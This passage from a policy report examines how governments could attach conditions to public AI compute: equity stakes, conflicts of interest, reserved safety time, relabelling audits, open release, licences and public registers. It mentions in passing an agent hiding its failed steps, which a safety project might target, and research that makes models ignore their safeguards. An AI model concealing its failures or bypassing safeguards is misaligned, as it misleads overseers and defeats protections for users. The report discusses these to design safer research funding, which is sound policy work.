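| 1% | 1% | $2 million | 82% |

If the state also has to wait ten years for $10 million, and could have earned 7 per cent a year elsewhere, the money is worth only about $5 million today. The programme would then lose money even in the second row.

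The best companies may also refuse the deal. Two per cent for $300,000 values a start-up at $15 million. But a start-up with a 5 per cent chance of reaching $1 billion is worth up to $50 million, and an investor who agreed with that estimate would accept 0.6 per cent for the same $300,000. At that price, the state's expected return would be $6 million, the same amount it spent. The $20 million figure therefore depends on the state buying shares for less than they are worth. Founders with better offers would turn the state down, leaving it with more of the companies that private investors had rejected.

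Equity has a practical advantage over royalties in AI. A share covers the whole company, including its secret model weights and the value of its team, so officials do not have to work out which products came from publicly funded compute. Equity also pays if another company buys the start-up before it has sold anything. A right to buy shares later, such as the one Britain's Sovereign AI fund negotiated, provides this return only if the state invests more money.

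Equity suits only companies that hope to make a profit. A university team that publishes its model has no shares to give, and neither does a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

### When the regulator is also an investor

A state that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to regulate it. Suppose the government owns 10 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion, and government testers find that the developer's new model could help people make weapons. If delaying the release would cut the company's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $5 billion. Officials might still order the delay, but they would have a financial reason not to. Competitors might also suspect that the government was regulating the company it partly owned more leniently, or giving it better access to public computers.

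The US government already faces a similar conflict over chips. Axios reports that the Trump administration took a 10 per cent stake in Intel and arranged to receive 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China. The government also decides, for national security reasons, which chips Nvidia may sell there. At that rate, it would receive $150 million for every $1 billion of sales it allows.

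One remedy is to separate the investor from the regulator. An independent fund could hold the shares, and its managers would not report to the officials responsible for AI safety. The regulator's budget should not depend on the fund's returns, and the fund should publish its holdings so outsiders can check for favouritism. Singapore's state investment company Temasek, which Woodson cites as an example, has a portfolio of more than S$434 billion and makes its own commercial decisions. Separation works less well at the top of government, because the same president or prime minister may want both strict safety rules and a good return.

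The state could also hold non-voting shares, which pay the same dividends but give it no say in how the company is run. This would stop ministers from using a small investment to choose a company's managers or influence its models' output. But the shares would lose value if a regulator delayed a product, so the state would still have a financial conflict of interest. Selling the shares on a fixed schedule or investing in many companies would reduce the state's interest in any one company, but a fund that owned shares in the whole industry would still gain from weak industry-wide rules.

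A government that takes non-voting shares also gives up control that might be useful for safety. A "golden share", like the one the US government holds in the steelmaker US Steel, lets the state block certain decisions without receiving a share of the profits. In an AI company, it could let the state veto the sale of model weights to a foreign buyer. This gives the public some control without giving the treasury a reason to want higher profits, but a government could abuse the veto to pressure a company over something unrelated to safety.

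## Which access conditions would keep public compute serving safety research?

A government that takes no royalties or shares can still protect the public's interest through the terms on which it gives out machine time. It has the most bargaining power before a project starts, while the user still needs the machine. Davies and Vipra make five recommendations for avoiding value capture:

- Protect compute policy from industry lobbying, for example with independent advisory bodies and a waiting period before officials can join companies they have overseen.
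- Use public purchasing to develop more suppliers, for example by setting aside some capacity to test hardware from smaller firms.
- Explore conditions on access, such as publishing findings and sharing trained models, while still allowing commercial products later.
- Provide the technical help, training and data that small organisations need to make use of the machines.
- Combine public compute with competition policy, for example by making dominant firms give rivals fair access to software such as Nvidia's CUDA.

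They acknowledge that specific mechanisms for the conditions "remain underdeveloped". Six conditions could fill much of that gap, and most have a precedent in public supercomputing or vaccine research.

### A reserved share of machine time

A programme can reserve GPU-hours each year for safety projects, so that they don't compete with fusion or drug design. The US Department of Energy already divides time on its largest machines among several purposes. According to INCITE (2024), the INCITE programme receives up to 60 per cent of the time at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) receives 30 per cent for research close to the department's mission, and the centres' directors allocate up to 10 per cent.

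INCITE also commits 10 per cent of its time to researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same scientific and technical reviews as everyone else's, but the managers consider them separately. A safety reserve could work the same way, so that a weak project would not get time just because it was about safety.

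A large compute pledge can fail if its terms are vague. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team responsible never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

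OpenAI told US senators that it would keep its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing to safety-related research over several years, according to NDTV. That wording could cover work by any team, which makes the promise easier to keep and harder to check. Britain's guarantee to its AI Security Institute is also hard to check because it has no published number. The industry association techUK said the new British allocation system needed more detail.

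A public programme could avoid this dispute by promising a set number of GPU-hours, such as 500,000 every quarter on a named machine. Any hours that good safety projects do not need should go to other researchers on a fixed date.

### Relabelling, and how to limit it

Reserving compute for safety research gives people a reason to describe other work as safety research. Suppose safety applicants request 4 million GPU-hours from a reserve of 2 million, while other applicants request 20 million from a pool of 5 million. The programme can meet half the demand for safety research but only a quarter of the rest. A researcher who wants to make AI agents better at long tasks could double their chance of getting compute by calling the project "reliability" research.

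Evidence from tax policy suggests that relabelling can be common. China gave firms large tax cuts if their spending on research and development (R&D) passed a threshold. Large firms raised their reported R&D by 31 per cent in 2012, according to VoxEU, but part of the increase was an accounting change. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was other spending relabelled as R&D.

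Tax records and advance audits let the economists rule out cruder tricks, such as inventing expenses. Relabelling real expenses was easier because Chinese accounts list R&D as a type of administrative cost. Compute programmes have a similar problem, because usage logs can show that a team used 50,000 GPU-hours but not what the work was for.

The programme needs a written definition of safety research. It could require a project's main purpose to be finding, preventing or controlling harmful behaviour by AI systems. Like NSF's 2023 safety grants, it could exclude projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect. Applicants would also name the measurement that would show success. A team that aims to stop an agent from hiding its failed steps would qualify even if the agent completes no more tasks than before, but a team that promises only more completed tasks would not.

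Two or three experts could then classify each proposal independently. INCITE's reviewers must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of the discussions those conflicts affect. This rule matters here because many safety experts work for AI companies or hope to. Borderline projects should move to the general pool rather than be rejected, so that applicants lose less by describing their work honestly. A narrow definition will still exclude some unusual ideas that turn out to help, which is one reason to keep the general pool large.

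Finally, auditors should check how teams used their compute time. Suppose the reserve supports 100 projects, and auditors find that five of 20 chosen at random did little safety research. The best estimate is that 25 per cent of all projects were mislabelled, although the true figure could plausibly be between about 10 and 45 per cent. Auditors should also examine every very large project, because one that used 500,000 GPU-hours would take up a quarter of the reserve.

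Research often changes direction for good reasons, so teams should be able to request changes to their plans in advance. INCITE reviews its multi-year projects every year and has refused to renew some whose aims had changed too much. A safety programme could do the same, and could give lower priority to future requests from teams that misdescribed their work.

### Free time for open work, full price for secret work

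The second condition gives users free computing time if they publish their results and charges them the full cost if they want to keep them secret. The Energy Department's two kinds of user agreement already work this way. Under INCITE's rules, paying companies must pass the same peer review as other applicants, so they cannot displace better projects by paying.

Suppose a programme has 10 million GPU-hours a year, which cost $2 each to provide:

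| Use | Share | GPU-hours | Cost | Fees received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 20% | 2 million | $4 million | None |
| Proprietary use | 30% | 3 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Open research | 50% | 5 million | $10 million | None |
| Total | 100% | 10 million | $20 million | $6 million |

At the same price, the $6 million in fees would buy another 3 million hours. If the programme gave these hours to public research, safety and open projects would have 10 million hours in total, as many as if no company had used the machine. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a similar arrangement, in which users could buy time when enough was available and the income would pay for more capacity.

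The extra hours might cost more than the original ones. If the programme had to rent them from a cloud company at $3 an hour, the fees would buy only 2 million hours, and researchers would have a million fewer hours than if companies had stayed away. The programme should therefore set its fee at the cost of replacing the time.

If no companies buy the 3 million hours, the programme receives no fees, but researchers can use all 10 million hours if it releases the unsold time early enough. If it waits for customers until the end of the year, researchers get only 7 million. Most of the money for the other 3 million is spent either way, because the programme has already paid for the chips and the building.

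A shortage of paying companies would do more harm if the government had counted on their money. Suppose it provided only $14 million and told the programme to earn the other $6 million. With no customers, the programme could afford only 7 million hours, and a 20 per cent safety share would fall from 2 million hours to 1.4 million even if the need for safety research had not changed. Promising safety projects a fixed number of hours would protect them, but other researchers would then bear the whole loss.

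Companies that choose the free option may still publish little of value. According to the Department of Energy's *ALCC FAQ*, ALCC does not allow fully proprietary projects, but companies may keep some work secret if they release "a meaningful list of research results and data". This compromise carries the same risk because what counts as meaningful is open to argument.

Listing the required papers, code, data and weights in the user agreement would settle in advance what a company must deliver. A company that failed to deliver them would owe the full price of its compute time. That would be $1 million for 500,000 GPU-hours, so the company would gain little by breaking its promise instead of paying full price at the start.

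### Open release and dangerous results

The third condition is open release by default. Anyone who gets free compute time publishes the findings, code, data and weights under a licence that lets others use them. Studies of genes, mice and patents suggest that this works well when many people can build on a result cheaply. The NAIRR Task Force recommended open-source release of products developed with federal funds, with exceptions for certain small businesses and for protected data. Neither exception deals directly with results that are dangerous to publish.

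Release is unsafe when it would help attackers much more than defenders. For example, researchers might find a way to make several popular models ignore their safeguards, and publish it before the developers can respond. Or they might train a model to be unusually good at hacking so that they can test defences against it, and then release the model. Model weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies after release. Most safety research is much less dangerous than these examples.

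Delaying publication is enough when someone can fix the problem. The researchers could tell the affected developers immediately and publish after 90 days. Results that remain dangerous need restricted access. The researchers could publish their findings without the details an attacker would need, and a public institution could hold the model and let approved researchers study it.

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane propose that NAIRR host models this way. Researchers would send requests to the models through an application programming interface (API), without receiving the weights. They would get access to most models easily, but would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. The host could limit what they asked such a model or how they modified it, and watch for suspicious activity. The Task Force's plan for NAIRR included a secure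 zone for sensitive data, with controls on who enters and what leaves. The same kind of zone could hold a dangerous model, though it would need strong protection against theft.

A company might exploit the exception by declaring its model too dangerous to release and then selling access to it. The declaration could even be honest, because a monitored service can be safer than published weights. But the company would still have turned free public computing into a private product. Four rules would make this less attractive:

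- A panel with no financial interest in the result decides whether it is dangerous.
- Each restriction ends after a year unless the panel renews it.
- The programme keeps a copy and gives approved researchers access, whoever trained the model.
- A developer who sells the restricted model pays the full price for the machine time.

The panel could be slow or too cautious, and academics need publications to get jobs. The panel should therefore have a deadline of perhaps 30 days and restrict only the dangerous parts of a paper.

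### Access to leading models as well as chips

The same hosting system could let researchers study leading commercial models they could never afford to train. Anderljung and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made this argument before the NAIRR pilot began. They wanted NAIRR to provide the hosting system, let researchers spend their computing budgets on it, and find ways to persuade companies, universities and government agencies to offer their models. GovAI made the same recommendations in its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*.

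Judging by their cost estimates, this might be a good use of a small budget. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, but a study of the model's bias against Muslims probably needed less than $100 of computing. About $9.5 million, roughly the price of training one large model at the time, would have paid for five such studies by each of the roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI at American universities. Prices and models have changed since then, and many safety experiments cost far more. But in the example above, 1 per cent of the safety reserve would be $40,000, enough for 400 studies at $100 each.

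NAIRR has adopted part of the idea. NSF's brochure on the pilot, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, lists API access to certain models among the resources researchers can apply for. Microsoft's contribution included access to OpenAI models on its cloud service, according to Tech Brew's *The US government just rolled out a new resource for AI developers* (2024). Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues also recommended model access for Britain's AIRR in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. One of the five authors worked at OpenAI, which would be an obvious supplier.

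Ordinary API access, which only returns a model's answers, is of limited use to researchers who want to know why a model behaves badly. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that an API can also let people train a model further or analyse its inner workings remotely, without giving them the weights. Companies have been more willing to sell ordinary access than to offer this deeper access.

Paying for access also sends public money to the laboratories that already dominate the field. The programme could limit this by paying only what it costs to run the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it could also gain bargaining power by expecting anyone who trains a model on NAIRR's machines to make it available through the platform. That would work for universities and start-ups, but not for large companies that train their models elsewhere. To get access to those companies' models, the programme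 would have to rely on payment, the companies' wish for good publicity, or a law.

### A public licence to weights and tests

Some companies will not publish a model they hope to sell, so the fourth condition is less strict. The company would own the model and could sell it, but would give the programme a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to run the weights for safety research and public services, and to let approved researchers do the same. For safety tests, the licence should cover every AI developer.

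Vaccine funding offers a precedent. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development with largely public money, asks developers for a "public health licence". In contracts that Law Insider has collected, developers grant CEPI a free worldwide licence to everything it would need to make and sell the vaccine, but CEPI can use the licence only if certain events occur.

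Governments have accepted a similar principle for pandemics. According to DNDi (2026), a non-profit that develops medicines, Article 9.5 of the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement requires each country that joins to develop policies for including access terms in publicly funded research contracts, particularly with private companies. The article covers only health products, and countries can adapt the policies to their own circumstances.

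To make the licence usable, the user should deposit the weights, with enough code and instructions to run them, before the programme closes the project. Test developers should deposit their private questions too, under the same protection as dangerous results.

Demanding terms may also drive good companies away. *Finding equipoise* (2020) describes how CEPI revised its first access policy after partners and others expressed strong views about how prescriptive it was. Funders could reduce this risk by following Whittlestone and colleagues' recommendation that larger amounts of compute come with additional duties, such as outside review of the resulting system. For example, a project using 10,000 GPU-hours might only have to publish, while one using a million would have to deposit its weights and let outside experts test the model before release.

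### Rights that take effect on a fixed date

The march-in record suggests that a public right is of little use if officials must first prove that a company has behaved unreasonably. Under the fifth condition, the public's rights would begin automatically if the user missed a deadline. Suppose a company finishes its free allocation on 30 June 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2027 | The company must have deposited its code, data and weights |
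| 30 June 2028 | The company must have published the results it promised |
| 31 July 2028 | If it has not, the programme publishes the deposit under an open licence |

The programme would not need a hearing, because anyone could check whether the company had published. It is harder to judge whether a company has "used" a result, so a simple test would be whether outsiders can obtain it on published terms by the deadline. The company could ask for one six-month extension, for example to finish a patent application. Dangerous results would go to the restricted system rather than to the public.

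Public supercomputers already take back unused machine time on fixed dates. Under the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals*, ALCC projects lose a percentage of their unused hours on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, and those hours go to other projects. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains why one of the department's computing centres needs such rules. On 1 October 2024, with three months of the year left, only 39.7 per cent of projects were on course to use at least 90 per cent of their original GPU time. Yet 23.9 per cent had already used that much, and some would have needed more.

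This is good evidence that fixed dates are practical for hours, which a machine counts, but weaker evidence that they are practical for research results. A company could meet the deadline with a short, uninformative paper, so the programme must compare what the company publishes with the list it agreed to at the start. The company could also go bankrupt, which is another reason to collect the deposit early.

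Staff still have to notice that a deadline has passed. Everyone interviewed inside CEPI for a review of its vaccine agreements said that turnover on its access committee had affected the committee's ability to meet regularly (CEPI, 2025). An earlier review, *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022), had recommended a dedicated officer or stronger auditing of partners' duties. A compute programme could automate deadline reminders and name one official who must publish the deposit if nobody has granted an extension.

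### A public record of time and results

The sixth condition is a public register of every allocation. The Energy Department already publishes lists of ALCC projects. The NAIRR Task Force wanted more detail, including each project's methods, data, expected value to the public and delivery dates. It also wanted NAIRR to report the percentage of machine time that went to environmental research. The same calculation for safety research would show what share of machine time it receives, which neither the American nor the British programme has reported.

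A useful register would list the compute hours each project requested, received and used, and whether reviewers classed the project as safety research. Two years later, it would also list what the team published, who owns the results and whether anyone else uses them. Rejected requests should appear only as totals by subject, since naming unsuccessful applicants would embarrass them for little benefit.

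Long reports can take time away from research while giving the public little information. Most of the figures can come straight from the machine's logs, and small projects could fill in a one-page form. The need for secrecy is a stronger objection for some government tests, because a project's title could reveal which model officials were worried about. The institute could publish its total hours immediately and the titles a year later.

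Teams may also ignore the form once they have used their compute time. ALCC requires an end-of-year report and can suspend the access of users who break its terms. The threat of suspension works better on universities that will need the machine again than on a start-up that has finished its model. For start-ups, the programme could hold back the last tenth of the hours until it receives the main results.

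Independent evaluation would cost more. The Task Force budgeted $5 million a year for it, just over 1 per cent of its proposed spending. The same percentage of a $20 million programme would be about $230,000 a year, enough for a small team to audit a sample of projects and follow up on their results.

### How the conditions compare

The conditions depend on one another. For example, auditors cannot check a safety reserve without records, and a licence to use model weights requires the weights to be deposited. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these terms against each other in a public compute programme.

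| Condition | Public benefit | Cost to users | Ease of enforcement | Fit with safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share | High if the projects are good | None for safety teams; less time for others | Medium: hours are easy to count, but purpose is not | Very high |
| Free open use, full price for secrecy | High: companies pay for what they keep | Low for those who publish, high for those who don't | High for fees, medium for the quality of publications | Medium: it protects time for research but does not favour safety |
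| Open release by default | High when many people can use the result | Low for academics, high for companies with a model to sell | High if the contract lists what users must release | High, with exceptions for dangerous results |
| Public licence to weights and tests | Medium to high | Medium: owners can still sell, but must share access | Medium: it requires a working copy | High, because outsiders can study the model |
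| Automatic rights | Medium: they matter only when users miss a deadline | Low for those who publish on time | High if the deadline depends on a simple fact | Medium to high, as safety findings can quickly go out of date |
| Public reporting | Medium, and it makes the other conditions easier to check | Low if the logs supply most of the data | High for hours, lower for later results | High if it counts safety separately |
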